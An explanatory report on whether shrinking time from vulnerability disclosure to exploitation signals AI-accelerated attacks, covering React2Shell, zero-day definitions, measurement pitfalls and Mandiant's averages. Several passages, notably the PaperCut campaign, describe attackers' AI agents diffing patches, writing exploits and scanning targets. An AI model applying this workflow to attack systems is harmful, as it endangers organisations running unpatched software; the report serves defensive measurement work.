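# Time from vulnerability disclosure to exploitation as a signal of AI-accelerated attacks

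## How a disclosed flaw becomes an attack, and the argument from timing

Time to exploit is the interval between the day a software flaw becomes public and the first known attack that uses it. Security companies and government agencies record it mainly to help organisations judge how quickly they need to install updates. Many published figures have fallen. AI models can now read code and write attack software, so the shrinking interval is now also used as a possible gauge of how much AI is speeding up attacks. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the time between disclosure and exploitation had "shrunk to days" and that AI would "almost certainly" cut it further.

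Whether the time from disclosure to exploitation can indicate AI-accelerated attacks depends on what attackers do during that time, and on who notices the attack and records its date.

### One vulnerability, from discovery to mass attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. React2Shell, a vulnerability from late 2025, is a useful example because so many people recorded the dates of what they observed. The flaw was in a server-side part of React, a widely used open-source library for building websites. An attacker with no account could send a specially built web request and make the server run code of the attacker's choosing.

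*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on repairing vulnerabilities automatically, points out that outsiders can seldom date the first step, discovery. The public record of React2Shell begins with the report to the vendor. According to React's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November, through a scheme that rewards outsiders for such reports. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the developers had a fix, and they began working with hosting companies to test it and put temporary defences in place.

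On 3 December they published the patch (the corrected software) and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182. A CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability, and its publication date is often used as the disclosure date. In this case the patch and the CVE came out together. More often the CVE follows the patch, according to *SoK*, and occasionally it comes earlier because of urgency or because the vendor will not cooperate.

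The developers held back the technical details until the fix had spread, which left others to work out a proof of concept, published code meant to show that a vulnerability can be exploited. A proof of concept may not work, and it is not an attack. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, put the first "real" public one at about 30 hours after disclosure and released his own some hours later. The security company Rapid7 confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December that one worked (Rapid7, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025).

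Attackers had not waited for it. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, saw scanning and exploitation attempts within hours of the disclosure, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Those attempts did not necessarily succeed. Davidson's use of "real" suggests that code that did not work was circulating in the meantime, so some of the first day's traffic may have been harmless.

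*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers exploited the flaw within a short period, causing simultaneous incidents that included the defacement of a website. By 12 December, one security company had confirmed more than 50 compromised organisations in the United States, Asia and the Middle East, according to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025).

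The last stage is recording the exploitation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added React2Shell to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 5 December. A listing date can only fall on or after the day someone saw the exploitation. React2Shell's time to exploit is therefore some hours based on Cloudflare's evidence, but two days using only the catalog date.

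Usually the catalog is the only source available. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of Luxembourg's incident response centre gathered the machine-readable evidence on 3,756 vulnerabilities with a dated sign of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was a catalog listing. Only 875 had a first-hand observation, nearly always from a honeypot, a decoy system set up to record attacks. None had a date for the report to the vendor.

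Exploitation can also start quietly, well before disclosure. A field journal by rfxn on a 2026 flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, describes 17 days of discreet probing, then the vendor's announcement, then a 72-hour surge after someone published a proof of concept. The journal deliberately gives no victim numbers, but it shows why the attack on a vulnerability is often two events with different dates. Time to exploit uses only the earlier date.

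### Zero-days and n-days

Exploitation in the wild means attacks on real systems without their owners' permission. These attacks use either zero-days or n-days. Google's threat intelligence group defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* explains that the "zero" is the number of days the vendor has known about the vulnerability. Once a patch is out, the vulnerability becomes an n-day, and attackers have to find systems whose owners have not installed the patch.

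Not everyone defines a zero-day by the patch alone. The security company Tenable calls a zero-day "unknown and unpatched" in *What are zero-day vulnerabilities?*, so its definition also depends on whether the flaw is publicly known. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, avoids the term in its disclosure guide. The security company VulnCheck uses the CVE publication date as its reference point, and warns in *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) that exploitation on that date does not always mean a zero-day.

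Two flaws in the programming language PHP show how the choice of starting date affects the measurement. Details of the flaws leaked in the autumn of 2026, before the patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z, reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded exploit attempts 12 hours before the fix and four days before disclosure. An attack in the three and a half days between the fix and disclosure was on an n-day if one counts from the patch, but on a zero-day if one counts from disclosure. The earliest attempts came before both, so their time to exploit is minus half a day counted from the patch and minus four days counted from disclosure.

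The same flaw can also be a zero-day for one attacker and an n-day for the next. PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, issued emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for flaws that attackers were already using, as SC Media reported. Four days later a different campaign began, and it started from the patch. (An older PaperCut flaw had a plainer history. The vendor released a patch in March 2023 and attackers exploited the flaw from the middle of April, according to the FBI.)

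### Why disclosure helps attackers, and what AI can speed up

Before disclosure, an attacker who wants a way into a program has to search all of it. An advisory narrows the search to a product, a range of versions and a type of flaw. The patch narrows it further, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the update to find the lines the developers changed, which are usually at or near the mistake. This technique is known as patch diffing. Vendors publish advisories and patches despite this risk because customers cannot install a fix they do not know about.

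The effect is much older than AI that can write exploits. In a 2012 study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Those early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of as much as 100,000.

To turn a patch into an attack, someone has to read the patch, write an exploit, test it and choose targets. The PaperCut campaign of 31 August 2026 is a rare case in which outsiders could see AI do all of this and how long it took. GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of decoy sensors, reconstructed the day. At 14:44 UTC the attacker opened an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory along with the old and new versions of the software. A little over an hour later, AI agents had compared the versions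 and developed exploits, which they tried on patched and unpatched servers. They then built a scanning tool that identified 462 possible targets, and set up a private lab with a vulnerable PaperCut server. At 18:39 they ran code on a victim's machine in Australia. The mass attack started the next morning and reached 11 organisations in its first 26 seconds. It eventually compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations.

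A second company, Blackpoint Cyber, found the attacker's working files in an exposed directory. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, describes a file that listed 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases the exploit had reached its trigger but the expected output never appeared, and in 60 the code ran but could not create an administrator account. The next round of attempts could start from those categories. Blackpoint found no new technique and judged that AI mainly saved human effort. A person still gave instructions and interrupted long scans.

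The PaperCut campaign shows how timing data can miss AI's influence. The work took just under four hours, but the attacker began it four days after the advisory. If this had been the first attack on the flaws, their time to exploit would have been recorded as about four days, and agents twice as fast would have shortened it by only about two hours. But others had exploited them before the patch, so the best-documented AI-run campaign of the year did not affect the flaws' recorded time to exploit.

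Other attackers have also automated the wait for new patches. In November 2026 Google described a framework it had found on an attacker's server. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that the framework analyses patches and generates exploits from them. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) adds that it watches popular web applications for security updates, compares the code, drafts an exploit and launches it without a person involved. Researchers are openly working on the same problem, and *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a method for generating proofs of concept from the code change that fixes a flaw, without an accompanying report. How well models do such tasks is a separate question from how often attackers use them.

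An AI agent may not need the patch to write an exploit. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw. He told his own agent roughly where to look, and *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it produced a working exploit against a local server in under a minute. He then posted his fix publicly for review, and about ten minutes later his web server's logs showed someone probing for that kind of flaw. The probes are weaker evidence than the exploit, because automated scanners try similar requests on web servers all the time. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that a rumour of a bug now seems to be enough.

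AI can also help attackers discover flaws. In 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Such help moves attacks to before disclosure, so they are recorded as negative intervals, or not recorded at all if nobody notices them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating time to exploit as a signal of AI-accelerated attacks rests on four claims.

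1. The recorded window between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk.
2. The record reflects attackers' real speed.
3. AI is the cause.
4. The change becomes visible early enough to act on.

If all four premises hold, a drop in the time from disclosure to exploitation would mean that AI had made attackers faster. The drop would appear in the published figures while there was still time to patch sooner, tighten deadlines or limit access to the models responsible. Each premise can be false even if the others are true.

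The first looks the safest, but it still depends on whose figures one uses. The security firm Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell to five days for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023. VulnCheck, which draws on a broader set of reports, found the timing in 2025 "highly consistent" with 2024. The choice between median and mean matters too. In an older study of 3,164 vulnerabilities with public exploit code, the median time until that code appeared was 2 days and the mean was 91.

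The recorded time from disclosure to exploitation can also shrink when attackers are no faster, because more people are watching for attacks or because some dates are wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found an example in their own data. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. After they corrected this, the number of vulnerabilities that appeared to have been "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86. PaperCut shows the opposite error, in which an attacker gets faster but the recorded time stays the same.

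Even if attackers have sped up, the cause could be something other than AI, such as a larger share of zero-days among the flaws they choose, or better public exploit code and scanning tools. The evidence linking AI to the PaperCut campaign comes from the attacker's own files and infrastructure. The four-day gap would have been the same if a skilled person had done the work by hand on the fourth day.

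The fourth premise is that evidence of exploitation takes time to surface. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, when the evidence appeared after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days, excluding evidence from days when catalogs added entries in bulk. The figures for any recent year are therefore incomplete, and a true signal could arrive after the decision it was meant to inform.

How much delay is tolerable depends on who is using the signal. Teams that install patches would need weeks of notice. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix KEV-listed flaws completely in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to data that Tenable contributed to an industry report. Agencies that set deadlines need a trend that will last as long as the rule does. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive that gives US federal agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, according to Infosecurity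 Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. CyberScoop reported that a former head of CISA's KEV section wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" about three-day deadlines across more than a hundred agencies. People who decide on access to AI models need the most warning, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and the PaperCut attacker's agents ran on a cheap open-weight model.

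## What "time to exploit" measures

Each of the four premises relies on a number that organisations calculate from different dates. Most of them call the result "time to exploit", so two figures with the same name can describe different events. Five dates in the life of a vulnerability matter:

- D is the day of disclosure, for which most studies use the CVE's publication date.
- P is the day a patch became available.
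- X is the day someone first published exploit code, including a proof of concept.
- E is the day of the first known exploitation in the wild.
- L is the day a catalog of exploited vulnerabilities listed the flaw.

Strictly, time to exploit is E − D, the time from disclosure to the first known attack. E − P is the time customers had to install the patch before that attack. X − D is the time from disclosure until someone publishes exploit code, whether or not anyone attacks with it. L − D is the time from disclosure to the catalog listing, so it includes the time people took to notice the attack, report it and process the entry.

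### One flaw, four answers

Suppose a vendor releases a patch on 12 March without drawing attention to it. On 15 March an attacker uses the flaw, and the victim's logs record the attack. The CVE comes out on 16 March, a researcher posts exploit code on 23 March, and a catalog lists the flaw on 30 March.

| Interval | From | To | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E − D | Disclosure, 16 March | First known exploitation, 15 March | −1 day |
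| E − P | Patch, 12 March | First known exploitation, 15 March | 3 days |
| X − D | Disclosure, 16 March | First public exploit code, 23 March | 7 days |
| L − D | Disclosure, 16 March | Catalog listing, 30 March | 14 days |

The answers range from minus one day to two weeks, and none of them is a mistake. Labels do not always make clear which interval was measured. VulnCheck has a chart titled "Time from CVE Disclosure to Known Exploitation", and its published code subtracts the CVE's publication date from the day VulnCheck added the flaw to its own catalog, which is L − D.

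Whether an exploit appears before or after disclosure can depend on which date counts as disclosure. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that most exploits come out in the first week after the patch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) cites a finding from the same company that public exploits appeared on average 23 days before the CVE was published. Both can be true, because some vendors hold back the CVE to give customers more time to update.

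The CVE date can therefore fall well after the real disclosure. *Vulnerability Forecasting* found a median of 51 days between the assignment of a CVE number and its publication. The flaw is sometimes public during that time. Disclosure dates can also be too early. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a 2026 flaw with a 2024 disclosure date, because a later revision had added it to an old advisory. This made the time to patch appear to be 744 days, when it was actually 21.

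### Why the first known exploitation is only a latest possible date

E is the date of the earliest attack that anyone noticed and reported. If the evidence is sound, exploitation began on or before that date, so E is an upper bound. In the invented example, suppose investigators search a second victim's backups in May and find an attack from 2 March. E − D changes from −1 to −14 days and E − P from 3 to −10, so the flaw is now a zero-day by either definition. X − D and L − D stay the same.

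New evidence can move E earlier but never later, unless someone withdraws the old evidence, so closer monitoring alone can shorten the recorded time to exploit.

The date a catalog lists a vulnerability as exploited is a looser bound on when exploitation began than the date of an observed attack. For *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) ran about 300 servers at a time on Amazon's cloud, replaced each after about ten minutes with another at a new address, and recorded the unsolicited traffic they received. Over two years, the servers received attacks on 63 newly published vulnerabilities. In half of the cases compared with CISA's catalog, the attacks arrived more than 30 days before CISA listed the vulnerability. Pauley and colleagues do not treat their own dates as the first use anywhere, since attackers may have hit particular targets earlier. Some of the catalog's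 delay arises because CISA processes entries by hand and usually publishes them on US working days, so a weekend can add two or three days, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026).

The delay before evidence of exploitation appears also depends on whose product has the flaw. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) dated the first public evidence of exploitation for vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. Among exploited flaws in the products of 13 large US organisations, including Microsoft and Google, the median gap from publication to evidence was zero days. It was 6 days for 26 other large firms outside China, 17 days for all remaining vendors outside China, and 175 days for Chinese firms.

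The exploited Chinese flaws were mostly in routers and cameras. CISA had listed only 6% of them, compared with 72% for the 13 US organisations. Mosk concludes that attacks on Chinese products are "observed later, not less often". Late observation probably explains most of the difference, since a similar share of Chinese flaws was eventually exploited. But there were only 63 of them, and attackers may also take longer to attack old routers. The dates alone cannot show whether an attack began late or was only noticed late.

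### How long exploitation can go unseen

To find out how early attacks begin, researchers need records from before anyone knew what to look for. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used such records from the antivirus company Symantec. Since February 2008, customers who opted in had been reporting the program files they downloaded, harmless or not. When Symantec later identified a file as an exploit for a known flaw, or as part of an attack that used one, Bilge and Dumitras could look up when that file had first appeared on a customer's computer.

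The 18 zero-days they found this way were in use for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a range of 19 days to 30 months. Nobody had previously identified 11 of them as zero-days. For 15 of the 18, attacks targeted fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the data.

One of the 18 was a Windows flaw that the Stuxnet worm used against industrial equipment. It was disclosed on 17 July 2010 and public exploit code followed the next day, so X − D was one day. The earliest malicious file in the records dates from 13 February 2008, so E − D was −885 days. Symantec's download records also began that February, so the attacks may be older. Bilge and Dumitras therefore advise reading all their durations as lower bounds. They had a public exploit date for only four of the 18 flaws. All four dates fell within a day of disclosure, although attackers had by then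 been using working exploits for at least eight months.

These durations do not describe all zero-days. The method depended on Windows program files that Symantec could recognise later. It missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, including some that attackers used through websites or in highly targeted attacks. The study does show that a flaw's public dates can make exploitation seem to start right after disclosure when it began years earlier.

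### Same-day dates, zero-days and n-days

Many sources give a date but no time. If a vendor discloses a flaw and an attacker uses it on the same day, the record has two identical dates and doesn't show which event came first. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat such a pair as an interval of anywhere from −1 to +1 day. Of the 590 vulnerabilities for which they had dates for both exploitation and a patch, 74% had at least one date known only to the day.

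Other researchers use different rules for counting zero-days. Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day if the first evidence of exploitation falls on or before the publication date. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, count it only if exploitation came before the disclosure date. If attackers exploited 10 of 100 flaws before disclosure and another 20 on the day of disclosure, zero-days make up 30% by Mosk's rule and 10% by the stricter one.

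Neither rule is always right. A same-day date points to a zero-day when the vendor's own advisory reports attacks. But the first recorded attempts to exploit React2Shell came within hours of its announcement. If they fell on the same calendar day, Mosk's rule would classify the flaw as a zero-day, even though the attackers were reacting to its disclosure.

For an n-day, the time from disclosure to exploitation (E − D) is positive and is roughly how long attackers took to act on public information. For a zero-day, it is negative, and its size is how long attackers used the flaw before disclosure, which depends largely on how well they hid and how hard defenders looked.

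An average that includes flaws exploited before disclosure as well as after it can fall without anyone working faster. Suppose ten flaws are exploited in one year, eight of them first exploited 20 days after disclosure and two 20 days before it. The mean time to exploit is 12 days and the median is 20. If the next year's ten flaws divide evenly between the two groups, the mean and median both fall to zero, even though attackers who waited for disclosure still took 20 days.

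The average can also rise when attackers haven't slowed down. If defenders learn to catch zero-days after one month of use instead of ten, those intervals go from about −300 days to −30, which raises the overall mean. For these reasons, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report positive and negative intervals separately and count the unordered pairs on their own.

### Mean and median

A few very long intervals can dominate the mean, even when every interval has the same sign. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years. For the 3,164 that acquired public exploit code, the median wait was 2 days and the mean was 91 days.

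Half of the 3,164 flaws had exploit code within two days, so for the overall mean to reach 91 days, the other half must have averaged at least 180. The median describes the flaws that people wrote exploits for quickly, while the mean mostly reflects the late ones. Either could change from year to year while the other stayed the same. Both are values of X − D, so neither measures the speed of an attack.

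*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports a "zero-day window" with a mean of 34.2 days, a median of 9 days and a maximum of 834 days. The window closes when the vendor releases a patch, so despite its name it measures how fast vendors respond.

Medians from different studies are not comparable if the studies' data differ. Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for exploit repositories and found that the median time from the CVE to the first one was 6 days in 2023 and 2024 and 1 day in 2025. They accepted repositories that held only a scanner or no working code. For flaws with evidence of exploitation, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public proof of concept. They counted only code that appeared in Exploit-DB, an archive of exploits, or in posts their system had collected. All these medians are nominally X − D, but the first public exploit in one collection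 can be missing from another or fail to qualify as an exploit there.

### What the recorded dates are made of

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's study is especially useful because it records the source of every date. Their software collects dated statements from CVE records, vendors' advisories, catalogs, honeypots and Telegram posts, which a language model sorts by type. For each vulnerability, the software takes the earliest statement about each event and ignores records that merely mention a related flaw. On 3 November 2026, the collection held 3,758 identifiers with evidence of exploitation. Two had evidence dated only after the cutoff, leaving 3,756 with a usable date.

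Of these dates, 2,401 were catalog listings, so L substituted for E in nearly two thirds of cases. Only 875 were first-hand observations. Most of the remaining dates came from the Telegram posts, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy have not measured how often the language model sorts those correctly.

Catalogs also add old flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021, the day its catalog opened. The history kept by Shadowserver, a honeypot operator, added 324 on one day in October 2023, and the researchers' system recorded 2,523 entries from another catalog, Previdian, on one day in June 2026. In all, 1,041 of the 3,756 exploitation dates fell on days like these. Such a date shows when someone updated a database. The exploitation had begun earlier, often by years.

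After setting the bulk days aside, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 69 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation a median of 4.3 days before disclosure. The 298-day median delay comes from the 2,389 with evidence after disclosure, and the middle half of those delays ranged from 28 days to about three and a half years. The 298 days mainly measure how long public evidence takes to appear, not how long attackers typically need, because most of the end dates are still listing dates and the collection includes flaws that were already old when a catalog picked them up.

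E − P was harder to calculate because only 590 of the vulnerabilities had a dated patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy removed 135 whose exploitation date fell on a bulk day and 89 whose patch and exploitation dates they could not put in order. The patch came first in 307 of the remaining cases, and the evidence of exploitation came first in the other 59, by a median of 7.6 days. For 50 of those 59, the evidence was a catalog listing. The patch date was often late too, because it was usually the day a distributor such as Red Hat shipped the fix, which can be months after the original developers released it.

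### How four corrections changed the results

The first version of these results, from 28 October, was badly wrong because 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) were mislabelled. The program that collected entries from Exploit-DB had to give each one a type, but after a revision the list of types had no option for a proof of concept. The program therefore stored these entries as sightings of exploitation, dated to the day the exploit code came out.

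Relabelling them cut the set from 5,620 vulnerabilities to 3,574, since many had no other sign of exploitation. It also removed most of the cases of apparent exploitation before disclosure. Where the patch came after the exploitation evidence, the median gap fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. If a data provider began making such a mistake partway through a series of annual figures, the sudden rise in early "exploitation" would look like attackers speeding up.

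A second correction concerned honeypots. When Shadowserver's honeypot sensors first detected an attack on the same date as the catalog listing, the software had recorded the listing as the source of that date. Crediting the sensors instead reclassified 949 dates from reports to observations. At the same stage, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy began flagging bulk listings, which excluded the catalogs' opening days from the intervals.

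They then noticed that 375 of Previdian's 3,302 entries had a listing time that matched the CVE's publication time to the second. The catalog had evidently filled blank fields with the publication date. Had they accepted those dates, 157 flaws instead of 69 would have counted as exploited before disclosure, in most cases by a fraction of a second. E is normally an upper bound, but a copied date can be earlier than the real first attack.

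The last correction affected only patch dates. The system had stored SUSE's republished copies of about 3,600 Red Hat advisories instead of the originals. Restoring the originals moved 49 patch dates earlier and added 12 that had been missing.

The formulas stayed the same. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could find the errors because they could trace each date in their data to a particular record, which is not possible with a published average alone.

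### Questions to ask of a published figure

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents two charts of mean time to exploit, both with data up to 1 July 2026. In one, based on the European Union's vulnerability database, the mean falls from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. In the other, the Zero Day Clock, it falls from 2.3 years to about three hours. Comparing the start date, end date, population and average each chart uses can explain the difference.

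The two charts use different end dates. The European chart stops at the day a catalog added the flaw (L − D), and the Zero Day Clock stops at the first public exploit (X − D). Neither requires an observation of the first attack. The start date explains little here, because both charts group flaws by the year of their CVE.

The population is the set of flaws that could enter the calculation. By 1 July, no flaw from 2026 could have a recorded interval longer than six months, so both charts were still missing the slow cases. VulnCheck's annual charts avoid this limit by selecting flaws by the year VulnCheck listed them, but they mix new flaws with very old ones.

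A citation can also misstate which vulnerabilities a result covers. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) cites Householder and colleagues as showing that 75% of CVEs have an exploit within 28 days. That figure can only apply to CVEs that acquired public exploit code, because Householder and colleagues found such code for just 4.1% of all CVEs within a year.

The choice of average can change the result even within one database. The European data for 2026 have a mean of 5 days, while the curve that *Certifying Ghosts* fits to the annual medians drops to one day that year.

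## Mandiant's average time to exploit

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, publishes an average time to exploit, which has fallen at every update since the first figure, which covers 2018–19. The average is the mean of E − P, the time from the patch to the first known exploitation. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 44 days for 2020 and early 2021. For 2024, Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites a Google analysis with a mean of −1 day. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, an introduction to Mandiant's annual report, gives an estimated −7 days for 2025.

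| Period | Mean time to exploit | Vulnerabilities analysed | Share that were zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | 112 | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) gives the sample and zero-day share for 2018–19. It does not state the 63-day mean, so Mandiant may have calculated that from a slightly different sample. The zero-day share for 2021–22 is from Cybersecurity Dive.

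### Which vulnerabilities enter the average

For 2023, Mandiant analyzed the 138 vulnerabilities disclosed that year that it had tracked as exploited in the wild. Attackers exploited 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days. The zero-day count excludes vulnerabilities in end-of-life products, whose makers have stopped issuing patches.

Counting from the patch makes sense because Metrick and colleagues recommended using the figures to set patching schedules, and nobody can install a patch before it exists. But this choice can shift the average by several days. In the 2018–19 sample, vendors released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of cases, but patches came about nine days after disclosure on average, partly because one Windows flaw went unpatched for five months. Counting from disclosure would therefore add about nine days to that sample's average. If the gap was the same in 2025,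 a mean of −7 days from the patch would be +2 days from disclosure.

Mandiant often has to estimate when exploitation began. When a report gives only a vague time, such as "mid-July" or "Q2 2023", Mandiant assumes the latest plausible date. Suppose a vendor patched a flaw on 10 May 2023 and a report dates the first attacks only to the second quarter. Mandiant would use 30 June and record an n-day with an interval of 51 days, although the attacks could have begun as early as 1 April, 39 days before the patch. Mandiant therefore describes its numbers as conservative and expects the actual times to be shorter. The average would also fall if victims and vendors began to report more exact dates, even if attackers got no faster.

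Mandiant's method has changed over the years. The 2018–19 sample included flaws of any age that attackers exploited during the period. Two of them, CVE-2010-1871 and CVE-2012-0874, had been patched many years before attacks on them were first observed in 2019. A single flaw exploited nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to the mean of a sample of 60. For 2021–22 and 2023, Mandiant selected flaws by disclosure date, which excluded cases this old. If the 63-day figure includes them, much of the later drop may come from the change in selection. Metrick and colleagues also relied on exploitation reports with a specific date, whereas the 2023 analysis assigned dates to reports with vague timing.

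The 2025 value is even harder to compare with the earlier ones because Kutscher calls it an estimate and does not say how many flaws it covers. It also appeared alongside statistics from Mandiant's own investigations, while the 2018–19, 2021–22 and 2023 samples came from separate analyses of vulnerabilities.

The samples are so small that one zero-day that attackers had used for two years before the patch would have lowered the 2023 mean from five days to about zero. The average can therefore be positive or negative depending on whether an analyst keeps such cases or removes them as outliers.

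### Reading a negative average

Kutscher concludes from the −7 days that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The conclusion is right, but the mean is poor evidence for it. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days.

The share of zero-days is better evidence than the mean, and it was already 58% in 2018–19, when the mean was 63 days. Attackers were exploiting most of the flaws in Mandiant's samples before a patch was available all along, so the mean falling below zero did not mark any particular change.

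The value can become more negative because vendors take longer to release patches, even if attackers are no faster. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 June and the vendor patches it on 11 June, the interval is −10 days. If the vendor patches it on 11 July instead, the interval is −40 days.

News reports on the series often miss these distinctions. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) gives the −7 days as a median, which would mean that attackers exploited at least half of the flaws a week or more before the patch. SC Media's headline applies the five-day mean to zero-days, which on their own would have a negative mean. The article also quotes two people from security companies who treat five days as the time defenders now have to install a fix. But no fix was available for the 97 zero-days when the attacks began, and defenders had more than a month to patch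 18 of the 41 n-days.

### How much the zero-day share explains

How far a larger share of zero-days lowers the mean depends on the gap between the average zero-day and the average n-day. If *z* is the share of zero-days, *Z* their average interval and *N* the average interval of n-days, then:

mean = (1 − *z*) × *N* + *z* × *Z*

Suppose the average time to exploit is +40 days for n-days and −30 days for zero-days. If zero-days make up half of the sample, the overall mean is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30, or +5 days. If they make up 70%, it is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 30, or −9 days. The mean falls by two weeks even though neither group's average has changed.

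In Mandiant's data, the zero-day share rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023, while the mean time to exploit fell by 27 days. With the invented averages above, the eight-point rise would account for less than six of those days. For it to account for all 27, the average times to exploit for n-days and zero-days would have to differ by about 340 days. That is possible, but something else probably changed too. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives faster exploitation of n-days as a second reason for the fall.

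The share of zero-days may not have risen in 2024. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) reports 78 zero-days exploited that year, down from 100 in 2023. That is again about 70% of the 112 flaws in the 2024 time-to-exploit analysis, though this is a rough estimate because the two totals come from separate counts. If it is close, the drop in the average from 5 days to −1 came from changes in the intervals themselves rather than from a larger share of zero-days.

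A few flaws could have caused the change in the mean from 2023 to 2024. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers exploited 182 days before disclosure. If four flaws in a sample of 112 had intervals of −182 days instead of zero, the mean would be 6.5 days lower, which is more than the whole change.

Even a real rise in the recorded share of zero-days may not mean that attackers are using more of them. SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* attributes the 2023 shift partly to better detection. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* suggests that the 2023 figures may be closer to the actual level of zero-day use in earlier years, when defenders noticed less of it.

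### What the n-days show about patch analysis

Patch diffing can begin only once the patch is out, so if AI makes it faster, the effect has to appear among n-days, mostly in the first days after the patch. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of the 2023 n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. There were 41 n-days that year, so these percentages correspond to about 5, 12 and 23 flaws.

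An improvement in patch analysis would barely change the overall mean. If attackers had needed only a day for all 12 of the flaws they exploited within a week, the share exploited within a day would have risen from 12% to 29%, a large difference for defenders. But the mean for all 138 vulnerabilities would have fallen by less than half a day.

The early part of the distribution looks much the same in 2018–19. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers exploited 12% of flaws within a week of the patch and another 15% later in the first month. These appear to be percentages of all 60 flaws, only 42% of which were n-days. That would mean attackers exploited about 29% of the n-days within a week and 64% within a month.

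The mean fell from 63 days to 5, but the share exploited in the first week was about 29% in both periods. The samples contain only about 25 and 41 n-days, and three more fast cases would have raised the 2023 share exploited within a day from 12% to 20%. Samples this small could easily hide a moderate change. Still, the data show no sign that faster patch analysis caused the drop in the mean.

Attackers were sometimes already very quick in 2018–19. Metrick and colleagues list two flaws that attackers exploited within hours of the patch, and nine within two days of exploit code becoming public.

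The larger change was among the slow cases. According to CPO Magazine, at least a quarter of flaws (presumably n-days) in earlier years went more than six months before anyone saw them exploited, but only two of the 2023 n-days did. Faster attackers may explain some of this drop, but some also comes from the stricter entry rule and from Mandiant publishing the analysis in October 2024, when the 2023 flaws had been public for less than two years.

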